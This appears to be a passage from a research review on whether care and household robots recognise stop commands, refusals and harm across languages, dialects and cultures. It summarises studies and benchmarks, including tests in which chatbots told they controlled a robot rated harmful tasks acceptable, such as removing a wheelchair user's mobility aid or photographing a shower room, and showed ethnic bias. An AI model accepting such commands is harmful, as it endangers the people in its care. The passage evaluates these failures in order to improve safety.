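Both recognisers had error rates about 12 percentage points higher on fearful speech than on neutral speech. The actors used the same phrases for every emotion, so different wording cannot explain the gap. A robot holding someone would have its microphone close to them, which would remove much of the effect of distance but not the effect of shouting.

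The absolute figures are probably too high for everyday speech. The phrases were deliberate nonsense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", so the recognisers could not use context to guess a word. Even for neutral, unshouted speech near the phone, Whisper turbo had an error rate of 18%. However, the researchers discarded recordings in which no words were discernible, which makes the results for distant speech look better than they were. The emotions were also acted.

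### Whether stress changes a speaker's dialect

Stress might also change which dialect a person speaks. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) proposes a design for Caribbean emergency call centres, where many callers can move between standard English and a creole such as Patois. It argues that stress weakens mental control, so speakers slip into the variety that comes most naturally. For many callers this is a creole, which recognisers transcribe badly. Software can still measure the higher pitch and loudness of a stressed voice without recognising any words, so a poor transcript combined with a stressed voice should point to a caller in real danger.

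The evidence for the first two steps is indirect. To support the claim that stress affects mental control, Galbraith and colleagues cite a study of young and ageing bilinguals who switched languages by choice and were not in danger. For the slip into a dominant variety, they rely on a general model of how bilinguals hold back one language while speaking another, which may not apply to moving between standard English and Patois. By their account, a 1999 study of Jamaican speech places most speakers somewhere between the two and able to shift in either direction. A frightened caller might therefore make a special effort to speak standard English to an official.

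The Patois results directly support the third step, that recognisers do badly on creole, though these results come from songs. The evidence is strongest for the rise in pitch. In a review that Galbraith and colleagues cite, 15 of 19 studies found higher average pitch under stress. In recordings of life-threatening emergencies, pitch rose from 124 to 200 hertz (vibrations per second).

Even if callers never change dialect, speech recognition could make more errors in emergencies. In BERSt, shouting and acted fear raised error rates even when the words were the same. A shift towards creole would probably add to these errors. To find out whether callers make that shift, researchers would need to compare the same people's speech in calm and in danger, but Galbraith and colleagues report that no collection of Caribbean emergency speech exists.

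### Using poor transcripts as a warning

TRIDENT treats an unreliable transcript as a reason to involve a person. A recogniser assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. TRIDENT takes the geometric mean of these probabilities as its confidence and counts anything below 0.7 as low. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/3), or 0.66.

A separate program rates distress from 0 to 1 from the voice's pitch, unsteadiness and loudness, and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A language model also checks for urgent content, such as a fire or a trapped child, so that a calm caller with a serious emergency does not have to wait. Together the three measures decide how soon a human dispatcher takes the call.

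| Confidence in transcript | Distress in voice | Place in queue if no urgent content found | Place in queue if urgent content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Routine | Elevated |
| High | High | Moderate | Immediate |
| Low | Low | Routine, with a check of the audio | Elevated |
| Low | High | Immediate | Immediate |

When transcription confidence is low and the caller's distress is high, the dispatcher listens to the caller directly, whatever the transcript contains. This makes sensible use of an error the software can detect. But Galbraith and colleagues had not validated the system on real emergency calls, and acknowledge that they had not rigorously optimised the thresholds.

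The distress score could be too low, particularly for men. The program classifies callers as male if their average pitch in the first three seconds is below 165 hertz, and otherwise as female. It then measures pitch against a baseline of 120 hertz for men or 200 for women. A man who is already frightened when the call begins, with a voice at 200 hertz, would be classified as a woman speaking at her normal pitch. Pitch would then add nothing to his score, although it can contribute up to 30% of the total.

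Quiet speakers are also at risk. Cohn and colleagues found that people with dementia spoke more softly and at a lower pitch than healthy people of similar age. Soft speech makes transcription errors more likely and lowers the distress score, so an old woman who murmurs that she is in pain could end up in the routine queue. The rule also cannot catch errors that the recogniser scores with high confidence, as might happen when it produces a fluent phrase that nobody said.

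TRIDENT takes 45 to 60 seconds to process a call on a small, cheap computer, or about 12 seconds when the caller is clearly distressed. That delay may be acceptable for someone already waiting in a queue, but not for someone a robot is holding. A robot would need a faster version and a more cautious rule. While it is touching a person, low confidence alone should make it pause and ask, even if the voice sounds calm.

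## Trials of robots told to stop and studies of how people refuse

Engineers have tested spoken stop commands on several real robots, usually with high success rates. But the speakers were mostly laboratory members or volunteers who knew which word to say, and people refuse in many other ways.

### Refusing without saying "no"

If a robot asks "Shall I sit you up?", the answer "I've only just got comfortable" is a refusal, but it contains no word that a simple detector could look for. *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020) collected indirect answers in English by asking people to reply to questions without using "yes" or "no". For example, someone asked whether they like films with sad endings might say that they prefer films that make them laugh.

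Wang, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages*, came closest to testing recognition of refusal across languages. They collected written questions and answers in eight languages, and native speakers labelled each answer as leaning towards yes, no or neither. In the five languages with large text collections, they used rules to class between 45% (Korean) and 64% (Chinese) of the answers to yes-no questions as indirect. In one Korean example, a person asks for headache medicine and is offered cold medicine instead, which amounts to a no. The table shows how well their best model, a multilingual language model trained for this task, recognised an indirect "no".

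| Language | Recall for "no" | Share of the model's "no" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 69% | 69% |
| Nepali | 69% | 62% |
| Chinese | 68% | 53% |
| Korean | 67% | 65% |
| Bangla | 60% | 47% |
| Persian | 58% | 53% |
| Hindi | 50% | 51% |
| Spanish | 32% | 26% |

The gaps may come from the texts as much as from the languages. The Hindi examples come from tweets, the Spanish ones from telephone conversations, and the Nepali ones from a newspaper. The Spanish test also contained only about 29 "no" answers, so the recall measured on it is very uncertain.

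Improving the model's average performance sometimes made it worse at recognising refusals. When Wang and colleagues added training data from other languages, the overall F1 score for Spanish rose from 0.46 to 0.49, but recall for "no" fell from 48% to 32%. The overall score for Korean also rose, while recall for "no" fell from 76% to 67%. In Hindi, recall for "no" rose from 22% to 50%. A developer who chose the model with the best overall score would therefore have missed more refusals in Spanish and Korean.

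Current language models would probably do better than this one from 2023, but one of its mistakes illustrates a lasting difficulty with keywords. A Hindi speaker asked whether people should stop paying taxes, and the reply was that you have to pay them even if you stop breathing. The model labelled this reply as a yes, and the researchers attribute the error to the word "stop".

People sometimes refuse without words. In Greece and Turkey, tipping the head back can mean no, and software trained on people who nod for yes could mistake this for the start of a nod. Silence after a question may mean consent, doubt, fear or a failure to hear. A person with advanced dementia may refuse food by closing their mouth or turning away, and a toddler may stiffen or wriggle. Carers who know the person often learn to read these signs, but a robot that responds only to spoken commands will miss them.

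Pushing is the easiest of these signals for a machine to detect. The Korean assembly arm that stops for "meomchwo" also stops when an outside force exceeds 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. A person who only turns their head does not trigger this force-based stop.

### Listening for one word

One engineering approach is to run a small program that listens constantly for a fixed stop word. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, built such a detector for a wheelchair-mounted arm that can bring a cup to the user's mouth. The detector runs on a laptop and sends "stop" and "pause" directly to the arm's controller. Other requests go to a language model after the user says "Hey Rudi". The arm can therefore halt even if the internet connection or the language model fails. In tests, the language model handled 55 of 60 spoken inputs correctly, and the detector halted the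 arm on all 20 stop commands.

This design protects the stop command from the language model's mistakes. However, the arm's software sends audio to the language model only after the wake phrase, so a user who says "that hurts" without first saying "Hey Rudi" may get no response. Xiao and Cossovich published no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the arm would halt because a caregiver said "stop" to someone else or because someone said a similar-sounding word.

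Other robots transcribe speech and then look for the stop word in the transcript. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* uses this method for the arm that three people tested, each saying "Stop" once in the recognition test. The arm stays still until someone says "OKAY", a risky choice because a person in discomfort might say "okay, okay, that's enough".

The 94% accuracy reported for the Korean robot arm is for "sijakhae" ("start"). *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* reports 100% for "meomchwo" ("stop") but doesn't give the number of attempts or speakers. The arm uses an online speech recogniser and, if the connection fails, switches to a local one that gets only 78% of basic commands right.

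Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenZilo*, tested a wheeled, four-legged robot with Mandarin commands. Participants wore a ring containing a microphone and a motion sensor, so they could stop it by speaking or by briefly moving the hand upwards.

| Robot | Language | Speakers | Successful stop commands | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair-mounted arm | English | Laboratory members | 20 of 20 | 0.21 s (median) |
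| Arm with "STOP" word | English | 3 people | 3 of 3 recognised | 1.41 s (mean) |
| Assembly arm | Korean | Not reported | 100% recognised, attempts not reported | 1.2 s (mean) |
| Wheeled robot, speech | Mandarin | 10 laboratory members aged 20–35 | 48 of 50 | 1.32 s (median) |
| Wheeled robot, ring gesture | None | The same 10 people | 46 of 50 | 0.49 s (median) |

An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 5 centimetres in 0.21 seconds and 35 centimetres in 1.41 seconds if it did not slow down first. The times for the wheelchair-mounted arm and the wheeled robot start when the person finishes the word or gesture, so they exclude the time needed to react and produce it. In a second test, Ding and colleagues measured from the moment participants saw a cue to stop the robot. The median time was 2.18 seconds for speech, with 47 successful stops out of 50, and 1.24 seconds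 for the gesture, with 48 out of 50. Some attempts counted in both tests, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The gesture doesn't require the robot to recognise any language, but the person must have learned it and have a hand free. It would be little use to someone whose arms a robot was holding. In the first test, the software recognised 49 of the 50 spoken stop commands, but the robot stopped only 48 times.

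### Accents, and the people missing from the trials

None of these stop trials compared speakers with different accents. In *Voice Command Recognition for Explicit Intent Elicitation in Collaborative Object Transportation Tasks*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024) did test command recognisers on ten people whose first language was not English. Five were Spanish, and the others were Chinese, French, Iranian, Italian and Mexican. All ten read English commands aloud in a quiet room, including "stop" and "no".

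The recognisers identified 93% to 96% of the commands correctly, about two to three percentage points less than on a standard collection of recordings. Accent could explain the drop, but the microphone and room also differed. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu didn't report accuracy for "stop" or "no" separately, so a recogniser could have done well overall while often missing one of them.

They then asked 23 other volunteers to carry a metal bar through a maze with a humanoid robot, directing it by voice or with buttons on the bar. Twenty preferred voice, although it was slower and more error-prone. The volunteers used only "go", "left" and "right", so the result is weak evidence of what they would want in an emergency, but it suggests that people will choose speech even when a more reliable control is available.

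No stop trial is reported to have included a child, an older adult, or anyone with dementia or impaired speech. The trials covered only English, Korean and Mandarin, and no team tested the same robot in two languages. The speakers were following a test procedure, not reacting to pain or fear, and no robot was holding the person who spoke. The samples are also small. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

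The trials did not include some of the people who would depend most on a voice command. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot for people with severe paralysis, who use spoken keywords to turn its gesture control on and off. If the recogniser misses the keyword for turning gesture control off, the robot could keep responding to movements the user no longer intends as commands. Xiao and Cossovich plan to study wheelchair users, but that work was still under ethics review when they published their results.

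### A Korean stop command, worked through

The Korean arm accepts a command only if the recogniser's confidence is above 0.9 and the transcript is no more than two edits away from a listed word. An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. The published rule doesn't specify whether a character is a Latin letter or a Korean syllable, which can change the number of edits. The table shows how many edits separate each of five Korean utterances from "meomchwo".

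| Utterance | Meaning | Edits in Latin letters | Edits in Korean syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| meomchwo | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| meomchuseyo | Please stop | 4 | 3 |
| geuman | Enough, stop | 6 | 2 |
| apa | It hurts | 8 | 2 |
| ne | Yes | 7 | 2 |

If the software counts letters, it accepts only "meomchwo". A person who says "geuman", a natural way to ask someone to stop, gets no response. If it counts syllables, it accepts "geuman", but also every other word of one or two syllables, including "yes". Neither version accepts "meomchuseyo", the polite form that someone might well use with a stranger or a nurse.

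The developers could add "geuman" and "meomchuseyo" to the list in minutes, and they should. But every language has many such phrases, and each one added could cause more false alarms. A longer list also wouldn't catch an indirect refusal such as "I've only just got comfortable".

The confidence rule also makes the arm ignore correctly transcribed commands when a dialect, an old voice or a shout lowers the recogniser's confidence score. The design for Caribbean emergency calls uses the opposite rule.

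### The several meanings of "stop"

Even when a robot recognises "stop", it may not be clear what the person wants. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examines 132 uses of the word by people giving spoken English instructions to a small wheeled robot in a remote location. The speakers believed the robot was autonomous, but two hidden experimenters interpreted their instructions and drove it.

Speakers said "stop" while the robot was moving in only 71 of the 132 cases. In 38 others, the word was part of the original instruction, as in "stop at wall". In another 9, the speaker was clarifying an instruction, for example by telling the robot to continue "until I tell you to stop". In the remaining 14, the robot had already finished moving.

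Of the 71 uses during movement, 59 seemed meant only to halt the robot, often because the speaker had noticed something interesting. In the other 12, the speaker seemed to be correcting or replacing the instruction. These counts are approximate because the classification relied on what people said next.

"Stop" can mean pause and then continue, end the task, or never do that again. *Making Sense of Stop* suggests that a robot can ignore the word in some cases, such as when it has already planned to stop. That is reasonable for a robot exploring an empty building. But when a robot is touching a person, ignoring a real objection is worse than pausing unnecessarily, so the robot should usually halt first and then ask what the person meant.

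During a lift from bed to wheelchair, "stop" might also mean "stay still", "put me down" or "let go of my arm". The people in the corpus were directing a distant robot, so their dialogues provide no evidence about which meaning is most common during physical care.

### Leaving the interpretation to a language model

A robot can also use a language model to interpret whatever a person says, instead of relying on a fixed word. In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested this on a talking robot that did not touch anyone. When a person spoke over the robot, a language model decided whether they were agreeing, helping, asking for clarification or trying to take over the conversation. The robot then carried on or gave way. If the person said "stop" or the robot's name, the robot gave way immediately, without using the model to decide.

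The trial involved 21 people aged 18 to 30. The robot successfully handled 104 of 111 interruptions (94%). The researchers excluded ten other interruptions, including five that the software missed because of a delay in the online speech service. Counting those five as failures lowers the success rate to 90%. This figure is more relevant for safety because a missed interruption is just as bad for a person in pain when a network delay causes it.

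The language model correctly classified 44 of the 55 interruptions it received. In three cases, it mistook an attempt to take over for agreement, and the robot kept talking. Two of these interruptions contained the robot's name or "stop", but the speech recogniser missed the word. Overall, the recogniser missed the name or "stop" in 4 of 47 cases. Speech recognition errors can therefore lead a language model to misinterpret an interruption.

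If someone tried to take over within the first five seconds of the robot's speaking turn, it could insist on finishing its thought and summarise the rest before giving way. Cao and colleagues based this behaviour on how people defend their turn in debates and interviews. It would be unsafe in physical care even when it worked as designed, because a person's shoulder may start to hurt in the first five seconds of a lift.

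The researchers estimated that a robot that always gave way would have handled 85% of the interruptions successfully. Its failures would have been unnecessary stops when the person was agreeing or helping. The language model did better in conversation, but always stopping may be the better choice for a robot moving someone's body, because it avoids mistaking an objection for agreement.

A fixed stop word has a social drawback too. Some participants were uncomfortable interrupting the robot with its name or "stop" because doing so would seem rude between people. A robot's makers can't assume that someone who knows the stop word will use it at the first sign of discomfort. It works best to combine a local detector that always halts the robot with a language model that detects less direct objections and can add a stop but never cancel one.

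### Objections that nobody voices

In seven cases, participants in the same trial seemed about to interrupt, for example by opening their mouths, but made no sound. The robot did not respond because its software detected interruptions only from speech. A camera might have detected these movements, but a person can also object without any visible sign.

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, tested whether a machine can detect that something has gone wrong. They used videos of 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. The researchers had the robot interrupt, make irrelevant comments, or give too much or too little information. After replying to each of the robot's remarks, the person pressed a button to show whether they thought the remark was a mistake. This recorded the person's own judgement instead of an outside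 observer's guess.

The best model reached an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The same method reached 0.78 on short clips of people who looked obviously confused, so it could recognise a clear expression. Seventeen people then watched 20 of the conversation clips without sound. On average, they spotted half of the exchanges that the participants had marked as mistakes, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The participants had often noticed the mistake but had not visibly reacted.

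A painful grip would probably produce a stronger reaction than an odd remark about a recipe. The participants also faced no consequences, and the button gave them another way to complain, so they may have had less reason to frown. The experiment was about miscommunication and did not compare cultures or test refusal. But it shows that a better camera or a larger model can't detect an objection in a face that doesn't show it, and display rules could make such hidden objections more common in some groups than in others.

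Janssens and colleagues suggest robots should ask for feedback where they need it. A care robot could ask before it touches someone and again at the start of a movement, and treat silence as a reason to wait. Asking in the person's own language would help, but the robot should also accept nonverbal answers, such as a push or a hand pulled away.

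## Tests of robot control models in other languages and cultures

Asking questions in Portuguese makes a robot safer only if the answers change what it does. Two simulation studies from June 2026 measured how well vision-language-action models, which turn words and camera images directly into movement, follow instructions in languages other than English. Other researchers have tested whether language models accept harmful commands meant for a robot, and whom the models would help first in different countries. All of this work used simulated robots or text, not real machines.

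### How an instruction becomes movement

A vision-language-action model works in a loop. At each step it takes in the latest camera images, often the positions of the robot's joints, and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". It outputs a few numbers that move the arm slightly, and the cycle then repeats with new images. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, write this as:

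a_t = π(o_t, l)

Here a_t is the movement at step t, o_t is the sensor data at that step, l is the instruction and π is the trained model. The instruction has no t because it stays the same at every step. If a person says "that hurts" halfway through a lift, the words can affect such a model only if other software changes the instruction.

Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on huge amounts of text and images. They then train it on examples of robot movements, nearly always with English instructions. A model that could answer questions in Arabic before this training may not be able to follow Arabic instructions afterward.

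### Success rates in ten languages

Dong and colleagues tested two models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. They used Google Translate to translate the English instructions into nine other languages. As a check, they translated these versions back into English, and the models' predictions matched those for the original instructions 98% to 99% of the time. The table shows how often one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the tasks.

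| Task group | What varies between tasks | English | Portuguese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the objects are | 97.6% | 62.6% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Object | Which objects are present | 98.4% | 96.6% | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| Goal | What the robot should do, with the same objects in the same places | 97.9% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Long | Objects, places and goals, over several stages | 94.5% | 83.0% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
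| Average | | 97.1% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 50.8% |

The Goal tasks suggest that the model understands almost none of its Arabic instructions, although its Arabic average could give the impression that it understands about half. All ten Goal tasks start from nearly the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. A robot that ignored its instructions and always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT scored between 6.4% and 15.2% in the nine languages, and the other model, π0.5, scored between 11.4% and 16.8%.

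### What the robot does with no instruction

*Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports LIBERO runs with no instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object tasks was only one percentage point lower than with English instructions, because it could infer the task from the scene. Success on such a task with Arabic instructions is therefore weak evidence that the model understood any Arabic.

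The next table shows how far success on the Goal tasks fell below the English level, in percentage points.

| Model | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| π0.5 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-VL with a GR00T-style action head | 2.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |

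OpenVLA-OFT did no better with instructions in any of the four languages than with no instructions. A misunderstood instruction can be worse than none. One model built on Qwen2.5-VL lost 25 points on the Spatial tasks with no instructions and 69 points with Arabic ones.

This pattern does not hold in every setting. In another simulator, SimplerEnv, four models built on Qwen2.5-VL almost never succeeded without an instruction. Their success rates fell by an average of 9 to 25 percentage points with French instructions, compared with 42 to 63 with no instruction, so they must have used some of the French.

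The two studies also report different averages. OpenVLA-OFT's average in Arabic fell by 46.3 points in Dong and colleagues' tests and by 29.8 in Chen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they used different versions of the model or different translations. But they found similar falls on the Goal tasks, of 91.5 and 89.0 points. Results on tasks like these are therefore a much better guide than the average for a buyer who wants to know whether a robot understands a language.

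### Why some models keep their Chinese

ABot-M0 and the Qwen3-VL model kept much of their ability in Chinese, although their robot training included no Chinese instructions. Both build on Qwen-VL, a family of vision-language models whose training data included a lot of Chinese as well as English. Chen and colleagues compared the long lists of numbers that one Qwen3-VL robot model uses internally to represent instructions. The lists for an English instruction and its Chinese translation were fairly similar, while those for French, Russian and Arabic were much further from the English list. In π0.5, whose base model learned mainly from English, the lists for all four languages were far from the English one.

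This similarity may explain why a movement learned in English also works in Chinese, though the evidence is only correlational. Qwen-VL's training also covered other languages, but this was not enough to preserve performance in French or Arabic. A manufacturer's statement that its robot uses a multilingual model therefore does not guarantee that the robot can follow instructions in a particular language.

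The size of the drop in success also depends on the action head, the part of the network that produces movements. With Qwen3-VL as the base model, average success in Chinese fell by 6 percentage points with a GR00T-style head and by 30 with a FAST-style one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the FAST design loses more of the instruction's meaning when it converts the base model's output into movements.

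When Chen and colleagues put one to three English nouns or verbs back into the translated instructions, π0.5's performance loss on the Arabic Goal tasks shrank from 85.5 points to 33.5. A caregiver could add such words when giving a robot a task, but a frightened patient who speaks no English could not.

### Where a movement goes wrong

Dong and colleagues measured how much each step of a robot's task depends on the instruction. They calculated how much the robot's next movement would change if the words changed slightly, and divided this by the effect of a slight change in the images. If the words had an effect of 0.6 and the images 0.2, the ratio would be 3, and the step would depend mainly on language. The ratio was high at only some steps, and at these steps the model's internal state also tended to differ most between a foreign instruction and the English one.

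The researchers then examined 100 failed attempts and noted the first irreversible error in each. In 53, the error was in moving towards the target, and in 18 it was in the grasp. Once the arm has reached the right object, the images usually provide most of the information the model needs.

A person is most likely to object after a movement has begun, when the model may be relying mainly on its cameras, so even a correctly translated new instruction might have little effect. Nobody tested this, because every run kept the same instruction throughout.

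Chen and colleagues describe one robot that was told in French to turn on the stove but went to put the bowl on the plate. Another robot, told in Chinese to put the cream cheese in the basket, went for the cream cheese but failed to complete the task, which suggests that understanding the instruction is not always enough.

### How well the repairs work

Dong and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. Developers first store the model's internal states from runs with English instructions. When the robot later receives a foreign instruction, software finds the five stored states most similar to the current one. If enough of them come from steps that depend on language, it moves the current state towards their weighted average:

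corrected state = current state + α × (English average − current state)

The correction uses α = 1 for OpenVLA-OFT, which completely replaces the current state with the English average, and α = 0.8 for π0.5. It adds about 1.3% to the running time.

Chen and colleagues retrain the model instead. They mix the robot data with 50,000 questions and answers about images, translated into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. During training, they penalize the model for representing a translated sentence differently from its English original, but only along the 128 directions in which the representations vary most. The table shows success on the Goal tasks before and after each repair.

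| Repair | Model | Chinese | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction while running | OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8% → 13.2% | 15.2% → 16.0% | 6.4% → 12.0% |
| Correction while running | π0.5 | 16.8% → 53.2% | 13.6% → 59.0% | 12.8% → 56.4% |
| Retraining | Qwen3-VL with a GR00T-style head | 95.5% → 95.5% | 10.5% → 77.5% | 22.5% → 92.0% |

The correction raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate in Arabic from 50.8% to 64.5%. Only about a tenth of that gain came from the Goal tasks, where success stayed close to what a robot would achieve by always doing the same thing. This may be because the software looks for similar English states. If the model barely distinguishes one Arabic instruction from another, the most similar states may belong to the wrong task.

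Dong and colleagues got much better results by training OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions, which raised its success on the Goal tasks from 9.8% to 76.4%. Training on only the half of the steps that depend most on language gave 72.0% and used fewer resources.

The retraining by Chen and colleagues had the best results and left average success in English unchanged at 95.3%. But they tested it only on languages in the training data, so it may not improve success in others, such as Portuguese or Thai.

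### What the results imply for "stop" and "that hurts"

Neither study tested a harm signal. The robots followed text instructions to move bowls and open drawers, and were scored on whether they finished the task. Any conclusion about how they would respond to "stop" or "that hurts" is therefore an inference.

The most worrying result for safety is how well OpenVLA-OFT worked with no instruction. It carried on based on the scene alone, although a person might expect a robot that doesn't understand them to wait. If it treated "stop" in Arabic as it treated other Arabic instructions, it would probably keep moving.

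The inference could be wrong in either direction. "Stop" is short and common, so a model might recognise it in more languages than it recognises "put the cream cheese in the basket". But a model trained only to finish tasks may not respond to "stop" even in English. Both repairs work by making a foreign sentence resemble an English one, so they can't supply a response that the model lacks in English. The stored states used by Dong and colleagues come from ordinary household tasks, so their software might push an objection towards the nearest stored task.

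Until someone tests this, a separate stop-word detector like the one Xiao and Cossovich built is the safer way to detect objections, though it also needs to be tested in every language the robot's users speak.

### When the recogniser changes the instruction

A spoken instruction first passes through a speech recogniser, which makes more errors for some dialects, for young children and for people who shout. *When Robots Mishear Us* adds simulated recognition errors to two existing sets of safety tests for robot-controlling AI, SafeAgentBench and POEX. It reports that these errors can lead a model to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors leave a sentence's structure intact but make it more ambiguous in a harmful way. Because the errors are simulated, the tests don't show which speakers face this danger most often.

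*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) tests a related kind of system, voice agents that operate software tools. It sorts speech recognition errors by the kind of word affected and counts how often the agent then did the wrong thing.

| Kind of word affected | Transcripts with such an error | Share followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 42 | 48% |
| Number | 104 | 34% |
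| Name of a person, place or thing | 128 | 29% |
| Word that shows what the speaker wants | 87 | 26% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 201 | 9% |
| Other noncritical word | 236 | 7% |

Errors in negations were over six times as likely to precede a wrong action as errors in noncritical words. There were only 42 negation cases, so the true rate for negations could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. Some transcripts also contained several kinds of error, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each. Still, two groups of speakers with the same word error rate could face very different risks, depending on which words the recogniser gets wrong.

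### Harmful commands in plain words

A robot that hears and translates a command perfectly may still do harm if its software doesn't recognise the command as harmful. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms and a camera, and asked it to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft, blackmail and taking away a disabled person's mobility aid.

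| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

Azeem and colleagues consider a system unsafe if it fails even once, much as a critical fault in a first test flight would ground an aircraft. All four models failed by this standard. The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving a user's mobility aid out of reach without permission.

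The researchers point out that the prompt about putting a wheelchair in the corner didn't mention the user's permission, and that many wheelchair users regard the chair as part of their body. Even if moving the chair is often just tidying up, as a defender of the chatbots could argue, these are reasons for the robot to ask first. If it doesn't, the user's protest is the last safeguard, and the robot may fail to recognise that too.

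The wording of a command also affected the answers. All four chatbots rejected commands that named "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

The name used for a group also changed the results in another part of the study. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty but did not predict this for a "Romani" person, although the two words refer to the same people. A test that used only one name for each ethnic group could have missed this bias.

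The safety tests consisted of text prompts to chatbots, with one run for each version of the prompt, although Lindahl (2025), announcing the journal version for Carnegie Mellon University, writes of robots responding to instructions. Because the prompts were in English, the tests don't show whether the chatbots would have accepted more of the harmful commands in another language.

### Newer safety tests and the languages they cover

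Leading models now do much better on tests of this kind. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) measures how often models cause harm, underreact to a risk, or overreact. The table shows some of its results for situations that unfold over several steps.

| Model | Harm | Reacted too little | Reacted too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.5% | 75.0% | 10.5% |
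| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

The two large models rarely caused harm but often overreacted, while the small models did the opposite. A developer may still choose a small model for speed, because it can run on the robot itself without a network connection. RoboBrain, a model made for robots, caused the most harm of the four.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve models as household agents in a simulator where their actions had consequences. They caused harm in 37.4% of the episodes that contained a hazard. The prompt told the agents that the home was real. Without that sentence, they often called a baby in the scene a doll and went on with the task. A stronger reminder cut harm to 30.4% and raised the rate at which the agents safely declined the task from 27.3% to 36.6%. If one sentence in a prompt can change the results this much, translating the prompt might change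 them too.

The published results of *EmbodiSafety* compare models, and those of *Look Before You Jump In* sort harm by type of hazard and by victim. Neither these breakdowns nor a low overall harm rate on either benchmark would show a buyer that a robot is equally safe for someone who speaks to it in Arabic.

### Whom a robot helps first

A care robot may also have to choose between two people who need help at once. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines whether language models make this choice differently for different countries. The comparison data come from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries in the audit tended to spare the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but the strength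 of these preferences varied.

Ng and Kasneci turned these choices into nine situations in which a robot must decide whom to help first. In one, a child and a grandparent are both distressed during the night. In another, a chief executive and a homeless patient both need a rehabilitation session. They gave the situations to four models in English for the USA, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of prompt and ran each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

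They then compared the countries in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the preference for sparing the larger group is 0.68 in the USA and 0.00 in Japan, the weakest of all the countries ranked. If a model helps the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one, the pair counts as concordant. If it does the reverse, the pair is discordant. The summary measure is Kendall's tau:

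τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Across 864 pairs, τ was 0.086, where 1 means that the model put every pair in the same order as the human data and 0 means no overall agreement. Mistral Large scored 0.315, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (0.069), GPT-4o (0.009) and DeepSeek R1 (−0.051) were close to zero. In nearly half of the results for larger against smaller groups, the models did not usefully distinguish between countries, usually because they chose the larger group every time.

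Telling a model which country it was in didn't change the average τ, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the average to −0.079. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.319. Those examples partly reveal the answer, but GPT-4o didn't improve even with them.

Ng and Kasneci report that the models were well calibrated nearly twice as often in English and Spanish (31% to 32% of results) as in Chinese and Japanese (17% to 19%). This gap depends on their definition of good calibration, which required a result to fit the order of the countries and also to favour the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person at least half the time. These preferences are weaker in China and Japan, so a model that correctly lowers its figures for those countries can easily fall below half. Judged by order alone, the Japanese results fit slightly more often (44%) than the English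 ones (39%).

Another weakness is that the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person was always option A, so a model that favoured the first option would appear to prefer them. The researchers checked for this by subtracting the same amount from every result, but that leaves the order of the countries almost unchanged whether or not the bias exists. In 64 of the 302 results where a model gave the same answer all 100 times, that answer was option B, which is better evidence against a strong bias.

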